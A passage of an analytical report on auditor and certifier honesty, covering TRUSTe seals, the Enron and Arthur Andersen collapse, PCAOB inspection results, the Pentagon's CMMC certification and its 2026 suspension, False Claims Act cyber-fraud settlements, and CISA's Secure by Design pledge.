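The economist George Akerlof described the underlying problem, adverse selection, in 1970, using the market for second-hand cars. It occurs when an offer attracts mainly the people whom the other side would least like to deal with. A well-known shop gains little from a privacy seal because customers already trust it, while an obscure site that plans to sell its visitors' addresses gains much more. If the certifier checks carefully, the dishonest site fails or has to change its behaviour. If the certifier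 mostly takes applicants' word, the seal costs both sites about the same, and the dishonest one has more reason to buy it.

Edelman derives a simple test of whether a seal is informative. It should raise a visitor's trust only if trustworthy sites carry it more often than untrustworthy ones do:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

In his data, about 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, against 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew this would have trusted a site slightly less on seeing the seal.

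Edelman also found signs that TRUSTe's membership got worse over time. None of the 28 sites on its list in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 two years later and 3.4% of 1,554 by January 2006. The 2006 figure is lower than the 5.4% given earlier because these lists include less popular sites. The comparison over time assumes that sites later rated untrustworthy had always been so. Edelman suggests that the seal kept its value because users were slow to learn and went on trusting it based on its respectable early members.

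Edelman's study has weaknesses. He sat on the advisory board of SiteAdvisor, which tested for things that TRUSTe's rules did not prohibit, such as sending registered users hundreds of emails a week. The results therefore show how well the seal matched what visitors probably assumed it meant, not whether TRUSTe applied its own rules. TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was a potentially useful monitoring tool but no authority on privacy. It added that two of the four sites Edelman had criticised by name were no longer in its programme, and that a third had appeared on its list through a database error. Such errors would have had to account for more than half of the 50 bad sites to bring the certified sites' rate down to that of uncertified sites.

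TRUSTe's enforcement record gives more reason for doubt. According to Edelman, it had revoked two certifications in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

In November 2014, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, announced a settlement with TRUSTe. The FTC alleged that TRUSTe had told the public it rechecked certified companies every year, but had skipped more than 1,000 rechecks between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe's chief executive answered that the skipped rechecks were under 10% of its annual reviews and that it had reviewed most of the affected clients every other year, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *TRUSTe settles charges with US FTC* (2014). The FTC (2015) approved the final order the following March, requiring TRUSTe to pay $200,000 and stop misrepresenting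 how it certified companies.

The payment was about $200 for each alleged lapse, a small sum compared with an annual fee that could reach thousands of dollars. The Federal Register (2014) notice describes it as disgorgement, meaning the surrender of gains, not as a fine. Under the order, each later violation could cost up to $16,000. In 2017, TRUSTe also paid New York State $100,000 after the state's attorney general found unlawful tracking of children on websites belonging to former TRUSTe clients, including Roblox and Hasbro, according to IAPP's *New York AG settles with TRUSTe over COPPA safe harbor program*.

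BBBOnLine, a stricter seal run by the Better Business Bureau, examined applicants in more detail. Only 3 of the 287 sites it had certified in Edelman's sample (about 1%) were untrustworthy, although the numbers are too small to rule out chance. But BBBOnLine had a backlog, had issued only 631 privacy certificates in total, and later closed the programme to new applicants. When certification is voluntary, a careful examiner may struggle to find enough customers. A legal requirement solves that problem by forcing the bad companies to apply too, but it does not stop them from choosing a lenient examiner, as the plants in Gujarat did.

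### Enron, Arthur Andersen and the audit regulator

Financial auditing is the largest and oldest test of the arrangement. American listed companies must publish accounts audited by an outside accounting firm, which they choose and pay.

Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, audited Enron, an energy company that hid debts and losses in partnerships it had set up. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $52 million, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. In June 2001 Andersen agreed to pay a $7 million penalty over misleading audit reports on another client, Waste Management, which was much less than it earned from Enron in a year. That November, Enron admitted to overstating its profits by $586 million since 1997, and in December it went bankrupt.

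Andersen's staff had shredded Enron documents, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and nearly all of its roughly 85,000 staff. The prospect of such a loss had not kept the firm honest. The formula assumes the examiner acts as a single person, which is probably one reason it fails here. The partners in Houston owed their income and standing to Enron, while the losses from exposure fell on the whole firm.

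Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act banned auditors from doing most kinds of consulting for the companies they audit and made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring them. Companies still chose and paid their auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, argued for making companies change audit firms periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Instead, the Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors.

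The PCAOB inspects firms that audit more than 100 listed companies every year, and the others at least once every three years. Its more than 500 inspectors examine between 220 and 230 firms annually, according to a PCAOB statement on its 2026 budget. They select some of a firm's audits, mostly those with the highest risk, and review the auditor's work on certain areas, such as revenue. A serious deficiency means that the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it, though the company's accounts may still have been correct.

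The board published its latest results for the six largest firms on 13 August 2026. The table uses figures from *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

| Audits inspected that had serious deficiencies | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| Ernst & Young (EY) | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
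| PricewaterhouseCoopers | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| These "Big Four" combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO USA | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The rates do not describe all audits, because inspectors choose audits that are more likely to have problems. The rates have also both risen and fallen. The Big Four's combined rate was 12% in 2020 and had more than doubled by 2022, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. Brokerage firms' auditors do much worse. Inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025, down from more than 75% the year before (Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026)).

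The PCAOB can fine firms and individuals, bar people from auditing listed companies, and revoke the registration a firm needs to audit them. In April 2024 it fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million for widespread cheating in internal exams, its largest penalty up to then. Firms seem to fear its inspections. Between 2015 and 2017, senior staff at KPMG in the United States obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB was about to inspect and tidied up some of the files in advance. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019 over this and over cheating in training exams. Inspections reveal less when the firm knows about them beforehand, as the announced visits to PIP also showed.

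### Who oversees the overseer

A compulsory fee on listed companies and brokers funds the PCAOB, so it does not depend on the goodwill of the firms it inspects. A central fund similarly paid the auditors in Gujarat. But the SEC approves the PCAOB's budget and appoints its board, so political pressure can still affect it.

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed the provision. The board's chair left that July, apparently at the request of the SEC's chairman, according to Canadian Accountant. The SEC then replaced all but one of the members. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired EY auditor (Parker Poe, *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members*, 2026). The SEC also approved a 2026 budget of $362.1 million, a cut of 9.4%, and roughly halved board members' pay (Accounting Today, *SEC OKs slimmer budget and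 salaries for PCAOB*). As of early December 2026 the PCAOB is smaller but still operating, and in November it divided its enforcement staff into five specialised units (Bramwell, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*, 2026).

These changes make the 2025 results harder to interpret. George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts them in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). He puts the odds that chance alone produced the Big Four's improvement at 1 in 14,000. Their combined rate was 8%, but would have been 14% to 17% if the earlier trend had continued. He also notes that the board finalised the four reports over nine weeks, whereas the previous year's four all had the same date. Firms have 30 days to object to a draft report, and he suspects that the new board removed some of the staff's findings. Kramer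 calls this speculation, since the law keeps the exchanges between the board and the firms confidential.

There are innocent explanations too. The rates had already started to fall in the 2024 inspections, whose results came out before the board changed, and the two smaller firms in the table also improved a great deal. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. We can't tell from this evidence which explanation is right. Corrections that companies later make to their audited accounts would be a more independent check, but they can take years to appear.

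The new board's plans may matter more than one year's figures. It wants inspections to focus on each firm's quality control system rather than on deficiencies in particular audits (Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*). It has also proposed dropping a 2024 rule that would have required the largest firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate those systems (Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). Inspecting a system can reveal why a firm keeps making the same mistake. But the colleges in Gujarat caught false reports by measuring the same chimney again, and an inspector who looks mainly at procedures loses much of the ability to catch them.

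### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The best-supported remedy is the whole Gujarat package, in which somebody other than the client assigns the examiner, a central fund pays the examiner, a second team rechecks some of the findings, and accuracy affects the examiner's pay. It is the only one of these reforms that researchers have tested against the old system in a randomized trial. It is also rare. In every third-party audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired the auditor directly. For complicated audits, where it takes time to learn a client's business, they suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year.

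Rechecking has the most support of any single part. Late in the experiment, audit firms with a recently rechecked client became more accurate even at plants under the old rules, probably because they realised those plants could be rechecked too. The PCAOB's record is consistent with this, but no comparable group of auditors has gone without inspection, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from inspection. Duflo and colleagues warn that rechecks alone would be weak if clients could still reward a lenient auditor by rehiring it.

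The evidence for paying examiners by accuracy is suggestive. Reported pollution in Gujarat fell through the first year, then jumped just as the accuracy bonuses began. But every auditor in the scheme became eligible at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump. Paying for accuracy also requires a trustworthy recheck to determine the correct answer.

The case for heavier penalties is weaker than their popularity suggests. They deter little if examiners are unlikely to be caught, and regulators hesitate to impose the largest ones when only a few examiners are left. In 2005 prosecutors settled with KPMG over illegal tax shelters for $456 million instead of indicting the firm. Many observers attributed this to fear that KPMG would collapse after an indictment, as Arthur Andersen had.

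Qualification rules, periodic rotation and the threat of disqualification have the weakest record when nobody checks the auditors' reports. Gujarat already had all three when its auditors were falsely passing 29% of readings.

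## The Pentagon's cybersecurity certification and the penalties for false claims

For years defence contractors vouched for their own cybersecurity, and the Pentagon seldom checked their reports. It then created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), under which outsiders would examine contractors. In July 2026, it suspended those examinations, four months before they were to become a regular condition of contracts. Contractors must still assess themselves, and the main legal threat to those that lie is the False Claims Act, which penalises knowingly false claims for government money. CMMC is probably the closest existing model for a frontier AI certificate, because it examines how an organisation protects valuable information rather than testing a product.

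### Why the Pentagon stopped taking contractors' word

About 200,000 companies supply the Pentagon, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Many hold unclassified documents, such as engineering drawings and test results, that would help an adversary. The government calls this material "controlled unclassified information". In early 2018, according to US officials, Chinese government hackers took 614 gigabytes of data on undersea warfare from the unclassified network of a single Navy contractor.

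Since 2016 the Pentagon has required contractors that hold such information to meet 110 security requirements, or controls, from Special Publication 800-171 of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A contractor accepted the controls by signing the contract and did not have to be inspected first. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general found that contractors were not applying the controls consistently. Congress told the department to create a consistent framework, and CMMC followed in 2020. Most of its controls were not new, but it added assessors to check them.

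From late 2020, contractors also had to score themselves against the 110 controls and enter the result in a Pentagon database. A later fraud case shows how wrong these scores could be. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, reported a score of 104 out of 110 in January 2021. In July 2022, a consultant it had hired put the true score at −142. According to the Justice Department, MORSECORP did not correct the database until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena. Officials could not tell from the database that the original score was wrong. One case can't show how common such errors were.

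The Pentagon simplified CMMC in 2021, after small businesses, which make up about three-quarters of its suppliers, objected to the cost and complexity of the first version. The final rule appeared in October 2024. *CMMC Phase 1 Begins November 10, Raising Complex Compliance and Enforcement Risks* (DeLong, Goertz and Hontos, 2025) describes a four-phase rollout. Self-assessments became a condition of new contracts on 10 November 2025. Assessments by private assessors were to start a year later and those by government assessors a year after that, with the whole scheme in force by November 2028.

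### Three levels and two kinds of outside assessor

The *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* rule (eCFR, 2024) sets a CMMC level for each contract based on the information the contractor will handle.

| Level | Information | Requirements | Who examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract information not meant for the public | 15 basic ones | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | The 110 NIST controls | The contractor or a private assessor, depending on the contract, every three years |
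| 3 | Controlled information in the most critical programmes | The same 110, plus 24 more | A private assessor for the 110 and government assessors for the 24, every three years |

The 110 controls include limiting access to authorised users and escorting visitors around the building. The extra 24 are meant for contractors that a foreign intelligence service is likely to attack. These additional controls include a round-the-clock security operations centre and a response team that can deploy within 24 hours. Prime contractors, which deal with the Pentagon directly, must impose the scheme on any subcontractor that handles protected information.

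Because a company's compliance can change over three years, a senior official must affirm every year that the company still complies. The Pentagon can collect these affirmations at little cost, and each one gives prosecutors a dated statement from a named person.

The private assessors belong to firms called CMMC Third-Party Assessment Organizations. Each team needs at least two certified assessors. The leader must have five years of experience in cybersecurity, five in management and three in assessment or auditing. Members need background checks, and the government assesses each firm's network before the firm may assess anyone else's.

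One private organisation, The Cyber AB, authorises all these firms. The Pentagon pays it nothing under its contract, so it depends on fees and other private income, and it must show the department its fundraising plans. An accreditation body that earns more as the industry grows has some reason to be lenient with new entrants, although the government also assesses each firm itself, which reduces this risk.

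The contractor chooses its assessor, as the plants in Gujarat did. To limit the resulting conflict of interest, the rule bars people from assessing a company they helped prepare for assessment in the previous three years, and it requires a second certified assessor from outside the team to review each assessment. The contractor must keep its evidence for six years and give the assessor a digital fingerprint of every file, so that later tampering can be detected.

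Government assessors can also re-examine any contractor, and their result overrides the private assessor's. Rechecks like this kept auditors honest in Gujarat. But the rule provides for them mainly when a result is already in doubt, and it does not require a random sample. A private assessor who passed a weak contractor would therefore run little risk unless somebody complained.

A CMMC certificate may cover less than a buyer assumes. The contractor specifies which systems are in scope, and systems that cannot hold or help protect controlled information are left out. For factory machinery that can hold the information but cannot be fully secured, the assessor reads the contractor's description of how it manages the machines but does not test them against the other controls.

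### How a contractor can score 91 and fail

Under eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, a Level 2 assessment starts at 110 and subtracts points for each missing control:

score = 110 − 5*a* − 3*b* − *c*

Here *a*, *b* and *c* are the numbers of missing controls worth five, three and one points. A control is worth five points if its absence could let an intruder seriously exploit the network or steal controlled information, and 42 controls are always worth five. Another 14 are worth three because their absence has a specific and confined effect, and 51 are worth one.

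Two controls carry a smaller deduction if they are partly met. A contractor loses five points if nobody has to log in with a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, and three if only remote users and administrators do. It loses five points for having no encryption and three for using encryption that has not passed federal validation. The last of the 110 controls is a written security plan, without which the assessment cannot be completed. A contractor that had a plan but met none of the other controls would score −203.

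Full certification requires meeting all 110 controls. A contractor that scores at least 88 out of 110 points (80%) can get a conditional status that allows it to win contracts while it closes the remaining gaps. It must close them and pass a second assessment within 180 days, or the status expires.

Suppose a firm lacks three five-point controls and four one-point controls. Its score is

110 − (3 × 5) − (4 × 1) = 91

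The firm's score is above 88, but it still fails. The rule lets a contractor defer only one-point controls, with an exception for unvalidated encryption. Some one-point controls cannot be deferred either, such as escorting visitors and keeping logs of who enters the building. The firm would have to fix its three gaps in higher-point controls before the assessor finished. The assessor may re-evaluate a failed control during the assessment and for ten business days afterwards, as long as the final report has not gone out.

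A firm that lacked 22 one-point controls could score exactly 88 and get the conditional status, while a firm that lacked a single five-point control would score 105 and be refused. The total is therefore a poor guide to who passes, but the rule makes sense because the five-point controls include basics such as correcting known flaws and protecting against malicious software.

The assessor also has some discretion. A requirement still counts as met despite a "temporary deficiency", such as encryption software that lost its approval because of a security patch, if the contractor has documented the problem and is making progress on a fix. It also counts as met despite an "enduring exception", such as test equipment that cannot be brought up to standard, if the security plan describes the exception.

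### The suspension

On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon halted the second phase of CMMC and gave a new task force 60 days to review the programme. "CMMC compliance is forcing innovative companies out of the Defense Industrial Base," the department said in a statement carried by CNA. Program offices may now require only self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2, not private assessments or the government's own Level 3 assessments, according to The National Law Review (2026). The duty to meet the 110 controls remains.

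On 3 September John Tenaglia, who heads contracting policy at the Pentagon, made the pause binding by instructing contracting officers to remove the third-party requirements from active solicitations and existing contracts, MeriTalk reported.

The department's main argument was cost. It cited Small Business Administration estimates of $593,800 per certification for a small business that needs an outside assessment and about $388,600 for one that may assess itself. If both figures cover the same kinds of expense, removing the outside assessor saves about $205,000, or 35%. Much of the remaining $388,600 presumably pays for the controls, which contractors have been required to have since 2016. The Pentagon's own 2021 estimates were far lower, between $4,042 and $117,768 depending on the type of assessment, but they didn't include the controls or any other expense beyond the assessment.

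The scheme was also short of assessors. In December 2025 there were 92 authorised firms and 633 certified assessors, 290 of whom could lead a team. Host (2026) reported in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* that the number of firms had reached 103 by May 2026. Payam Pourkhomami, whose company OSIbeyond does not carry out assessments, told Host that roughly 1% of the 100,000 companies that needed a Level 2 certificate had one. Certifying 100,000 companies every three years would require each of the 103 firms to finish more than six assessments a week.

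GAO had warned about this in March 2026. The Pentagon relied on the private sector to supply enough assessors but had no plan for a shortage. Officials told GAO that such factors were outside the department's control and that it could waive the requirement if necessary. GAO replied that frequent waivers could defeat the purpose of the programme. The EU had a similar shortage of notified bodies.

### What the review has found so far

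The Pentagon asked contractors to submit their views by mid-August. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, lists the seven questions, which include what drives the costs, which controls work best and whether self-assessments improve security in practice. The Pentagon received more than 1,100 responses, totaling over 10,000 pages. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, said more than half of the respondents supported the hold. This was not a representative poll, because companies chose whether to reply and the request's title included the phrase "Reducing Compliance Burden".

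Davies concluded from the feedback that a certificate records compliance on a particular day and does not amount to security, and that small firms bear a disproportionate share of the cost. Davies also concluded that CMMC did little for manufacturing equipment, which is consistent with the light treatment of factory machines under the scoping rules. The criticism that a certificate records only a single day applies to almost any certificate, and also to self-assessments.

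A third complaint is that the government marks controlled information inconsistently. DefenseScoop quoted officials who acknowledged that this had created "operational friction". If an agency stamps a whole package of drawings as controlled when only one page is sensitive, every supplier that receives the package must implement the 110 controls. Cummings (2026), in *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*, reports that universities, which also do research for the Pentagon, asked for more flexible requirements.

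The task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps by late October, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). On 18 November a House small business subcommittee heard from contractors, including Lyndon Lattie, who runs a five-person company called SmartCert. He said the company had been quoted just under $200,000 to prepare for a Level 2 assessment, pay the assessor and make any necessary fixes. He added that the task force had concluded that clearer marking was the best way to reduce the number of companies facing such costs.

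Allison Giddens, who co-owns a precision manufacturer in Georgia, told the subcommittee that engineering drawings cannot be neatly redacted, because a heat-treatment shop needs the details to do its work. She wanted agencies to mark information accurately at the source and answer subcontractors' questions by a set deadline. MeriTalk reported that two witnesses proposed shared secure online environments, so that each small supplier would not have to build its own. The pause was still in force during the hearing, two months after the review period had ended.

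### Was the pause justified?

The shortage of assessors is a good argument for delay. If the requirement had taken full effect with about 1% of companies certified, the Pentagon would have had to exclude most of its suppliers from some contracts or grant waivers on a large scale. Smaller firms would probably have suffered most, since they have less money and less influence with a busy assessor. Some suppliers had told Reuters that the costs and long waits were making them reconsider defence work.

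A shortage of assessors is a reason to examine fewer companies, but the Pentagon stopped requiring outside certification for all of them. The halt also covers Level 3, where government staff examine the contractors in the most critical programmes. Those contractors must first obtain a private Level 2 certificate, which explains part of the difficulty, but the Pentagon could have kept that requirement for this much smaller group. The department says it will still carry out selected government-led assessments against the 110 controls, although according to Mondaq (2026) it will not mandate new Level 3 assessments during the suspension.

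Cost is a weaker argument against third-party certification than the official figures suggest. On those figures, a company that assesses itself still spends about two-thirds as much ($388,600 rather than $593,800), unless it skips the controls. Some of the savings may therefore come from contractors skipping controls they had already agreed to implement. Neither figure separates spending on security from spending on paperwork, which is the breakdown a reformer would most need.

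The assessment industry has defended outside checks. Redspin, which sells assessments, proposes in *Reforming CMMC RFI* to keep independent verification for the information and contracts that carry the most risk and to put less weight on paperwork. The Cyber AB also supports cutting unnecessary cost and duplicate documentation. Both have an interest in the outcome, as do the contractors who want the requirement gone, but concentrating scarce assessors on the riskiest contracts is sensible.

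Random rechecks would be another way to manage with few assessors. Rechecking 2% of 100,000 self-assessed companies each year would take 2,000 visits, or about 20 for each authorised firm, and every contractor would face some risk of a visit. Rechecks worked on the auditors in Gujarat, but nobody has tested whether they would work on contractors.

Some demand for certificates has survived the pause. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) describes a survey by Redspin in which 78.2% of contractors were still working towards certification or already had it. Only 23.3% of prime contractors were relaxing the requirement for their subcontractors, and 39.5% had not decided. The survey probably overstates demand, since Redspin sells assessments and is more likely to reach firms that want one. The figures for prime contractors matter more, because a prime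 that keeps requiring certificates can enforce the scheme without the Pentagon.

### The False Claims Act

Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863, after suppliers cheated the Union army during the Civil War. The Act penalises anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for government money or makes a false statement material to such a claim. A claim is a request for payment, so an invoice counts. A contractor that reports an invented security score and then bills for its work may be making a false claim with every invoice.

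A company that loses in court owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. In 2025 the Justice Department set that penalty at between $14,308 and $28,619. Suppose a contractor sent 20 invoices and a court found that its poor security had made the work worth $300,000 less to the government. Triple damages would be $900,000, and the penalties would add between $286,160 and $572,380. The $300,000 would be hard to establish, because a well-made component works just as well if the factory's network was insecure. Most cybersecurity cases have ended in settlements, so courts have said little about how to measure the loss.

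A company acts "knowingly" if it knows the information is false, deliberately avoids finding out, or recklessly disregards whether it is true. The government does not have to prove an intent to defraud, but honest mistakes and ordinary carelessness do not count. A contractor therefore has a defence if it misunderstood one control, but probably not if it entered a score of 110 without checking.

Liability is also limited to violations that are material. In 2016 the Supreme Court held that when the government pays a claim in full despite knowing that the contractor broke a rule, this is very strong evidence that the rule was not material. A contractor could now cite the Pentagon's complaints about CMMC to argue that officials did not much care about the details, but the argument is weak as long as the department keeps the 110 controls in its contracts. Mondaq's analysis of the suspension advises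 contractors to treat a self-assessment as rigorously as an outside one, because an unsupported score can still lead to a false-claims case.

The Act also lets a private person with evidence of fraud, often an employee, sue on the government's behalf. The complaint stays secret while the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take over the case. The whistleblower normally receives 15% to 25% of any money recovered if the department takes over, and 25% to 30% if it does not. The Act forbids employers to retaliate. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida ruled these private suits unconstitutional, a view that other courts had rejected, and the ruling was appealed.

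### The cybersecurity settlements

The Justice Department started its Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative in 2021 to apply the Act to contractors that misstate their cybersecurity. The table lists some of the main settlements over defence contracts, with amounts from the department's announcements.

| Defendant | Settled | Amount | Whistleblower's share | Allegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne | July 2022 | $9 million | $2.61 million | Misrepresented its compliance to win Pentagon and NASA contracts |
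| Pennsylvania State University | October 2024 | $1.25 million | $250,000 | Lacked required controls on 15 contracts and misstated when it would add them |
| MORSECORP | March 2025 | $4.6 million | $851,000 | Reported a score of 104 and left it uncorrected after learning of the −142 |
| Raytheon and Nightwing | May 2025 | $8.4 million | $1.51 million | Used a noncompliant internal system on 29 contracts and subcontracts |
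| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | September 2025 | $875,000 | $201,250 | Lacked antivirus tools in a research laboratory and submitted a false score |
| ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace | November 2026 | $13 million | $2.35 million | Lacked dozens of controls and proper assessments |

The offence in these cases was the false statement about security, so the government did not have to show that hackers had stolen anything. In July 2025 the gene-sequencing company Illumina paid $9.8 million over allegations that it had sold federal agencies machines with vulnerable software, and the Justice Department said the claims were false whether or not any breach had occurred. In a 2024 case that did involve a leak, the consulting firm Guidehouse and a subcontractor paid $11.3 million. They had not finished the required security testing of a website for New York's rent relief programme, and applicants'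 personal details appeared online.

The Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) describes allegations covering January 2018 to October 2024 against ILC Dover, a company known for making NASA's spacesuits, and its affiliate. The companies allegedly went long stretches without proper security plans and kept engineering documents with an outside cloud provider without making sure that it met the required standard. One of them allegedly submitted no current self-assessment to the Pentagon for almost four years.

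Evidence of what ILC knew came from outside consultants, who told the companies in November 2018 and again in September 2024 that their systems lacked dozens of controls. The government calculated that those findings would have produced scores of −59 and 21 if ILC had kept the plans needed for scoring. The former director of cybersecurity brought the lawsuit. ILC did not admit liability, and no court has decided whether the allegations were true.

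In both the ILC and MORSECORP cases, the government used a consultant's warning as evidence, so a manager who wants to limit legal risk might prefer not to hire a consultant. The Act counts deliberate ignorance as knowledge partly to remove that temptation, but deliberate ignorance is harder to prove than knowledge documented in a written report. A compulsory outside assessment avoids the problem because every company gets a report whether it wants one or not.

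### What liability can and cannot replace

Contractors are liable for false claims even if no assessor visits them. Contractors that deceive an assessor are also liable, because a company that hides a server during the assessment and then affirms its compliance has made a false statement. The government doesn't need many examiners, because the insiders who sue already know where the gaps are. People with security or engineering jobs inside the organisation brought all six cases in the table.

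Relying on insiders to report false claims is also the main weakness of this enforcement. Large contractors and universities have cybersecurity staff who know the rules and may fall out with their managers. But CMMC was also meant to cover many firms the size of a five-person machine shop, where the owner who entered a false score may be the only person who could recognise it.

The formula for an examiner's honesty also gives a rough estimate of the deterrent here. Suppose a small contractor could save the whole $388,600 by inventing its score, and would pay $4.6 million, as MORSECORP did, if caught. Lying would save it money on average unless the chance of exposure was above about 8% ($388,600 divided by $4.6 million). Nobody knows the true chance, because nobody knows how many contractors lie, but the Justice Department announces only a handful of these settlements a year, and roughly 100,000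 companies may need the Level 2 controls. The calculation leaves out the contracts a dishonest firm would lose, which would strengthen the deterrent. It also ignores that a small firm probably could not pay $4.6 million, which would weaken it.

Liability is also slow. ILC's alleged conduct began in 2018, and the settlement came in 2026. The Raytheon case concerned work between 2015 and 2021, and the companies paid in 2025. If a foreign government had copied the drawings in the meantime, the payment would not have undone the harm. A certificate is also meant to help a contracting officer judge which of two bidders is secure today, and the officer cannot judge that from the threat of a lawsuit.

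The False Claims Act applies only when a company has claimed government money, and it does not penalize a contractor that is careless about security but truthful about it. If a firm honestly reports a score of 21, someone else has to decide whether to give it the contract. Self-assessment backed by the Act therefore still needs a standard to report against and a buyer willing to turn down a bad score. CMMC supplied both through its scoring rules and 88-point threshold, which still apply to self-assessments during the pause.

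An AI company that sold a model to a federal agency and knowingly misstated its security could face the same penalties. These penalties generally would not apply to a company that broke a public promise about testing its models, unless the promise had also affected a government payment. Consumer-protection and securities law would more likely apply to such a promise.

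## Voluntary cybersecurity pledges and whether anyone checked them

The False Claims Act covers only companies that claim government money. Governments have often asked other technology companies for promises instead, and there is enough evidence on two of these efforts to show what followed. In the United States, several hundred software companies have signed a security pledge since May 2024, but the independent review that officials planned seems never to have happened. In the United Kingdom, researchers have checked every year since 2018 whether makers of connected devices follow one part of a voluntary government code, and Parliament has since made that part compulsory.

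### The Secure by Design pledge

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US government networks and critical infrastructure from hackers, launched its Secure by Design pledge in May 2024. The agency wanted software makers to prevent common security flaws instead of leaving customers to cope with them. The pledge covers business software, including cloud services, and has seven goals. According to CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge*, signatories make a legally non-binding promise of "a good-faith effort to work towards the goals" over the following year.

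| Goal | What should improve | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | More customers log in with a second proof of identity | Adoption figures over time, by type of user |
| Default passwords | Fewer products ship with the same password on every copy | The number of products that still have them |
| Classes of vulnerability | At least one type of flaw, which the company picks, becomes rarer | An analysis of root causes, or a roadmap |
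| Security patches | More customers install fixes | The share of users on each version |
| Vulnerability disclosure policy | Outsiders can test products and report flaws without being sued | The published policy |
| Vulnerability records | Entries in the public catalogue of known flaws are prompt and complete | Records that give the type of flaw and the product affected |
| Evidence of intrusions | Customers get the activity logs they need to investigate a break-in | The company's policy on providing and keeping logs |

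Each company has a year from the day it signs, so the first group had until 8 May 2025. A company that makes measurable progress on a goal should document it publicly within the year. If it makes none, CISA encourages it to tell the agency what it tried and what got in the way, and to publish its approach so that others can learn from it.

The company also chooses its own measure of progress. It can act on all its products, or start with a few and publish a roadmap for the others. For multi-factor authentication and patches, it can show progress by citing either what customers did or a change in the product. A company that turns on multi-factor authentication by default in one of its 20 products and publishes a roadmap for the other 19 has kept its promise on that goal, and so has a competitor that turned it on in every product. Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026)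 notes that signatories have no common audit format or scoring model, so a buyer cannot easily compare them.

The goal on disclosure policies is much firmer. Within a year, the company has to publish a policy that permits testing, promises not to sue people who follow the rules in good faith, provides a channel for reports and allows researchers to publish what they find. Anyone can check online whether it has done so.

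CISA originally wanted firmer commitments on the other goals too, but industry executives pushed back, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The week the pledge launched, Resilient Cyber's *A Digital Scouts Honor* (2024) criticized it as soft, comparing it to a scout's promise, which means something only if you already trust the scout.

### How many signatories reported progress

Companies signed the pledge quickly. In *Building a Secure by Design Ecosystem*, Easterly, then CISA's director, counted 68 signers at the launch and more than 250 a few months later. CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge Signers* has since listed 267. Bright Defense, a security company, put the total at 367 in July 2026. That figure may be a typing error for 267, although Bright Defense repeats it throughout its article.

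Far fewer companies published results. After six months, Jack Cable, who helped run the programme, said that "maybe 15 or so" reports showed concrete, measurable progress. The pledge then had 248 signatories, according to The Record's *CISA's Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress*. In June 2025, a month after the first deadline, CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* listed ten companies, including Amazon Web Services (AWS), Cloudflare and Microsoft. Even if all ten had signed on the first day, they would be only 15% of the 68 companies whose year had just ended.

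CISA's list was incomplete. Bugcrowd, a signatory that runs disclosure programmes for other companies, said that Tenable, Trend Micro and Vanta had shared detailed progress, and Bright Defense mentions a report that Sophos published in July 2025. These four bring the total to 14 companies, about 5% of the 267 signatories. Others have probably reported too, but it would take nearly ten times as many companies to reach half the signatories.

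Some listed companies also covered only part of the pledge. All three entries for AWS concern multi-factor authentication, for example, and both entries for Snowflake, a data storage company, concern passwords.

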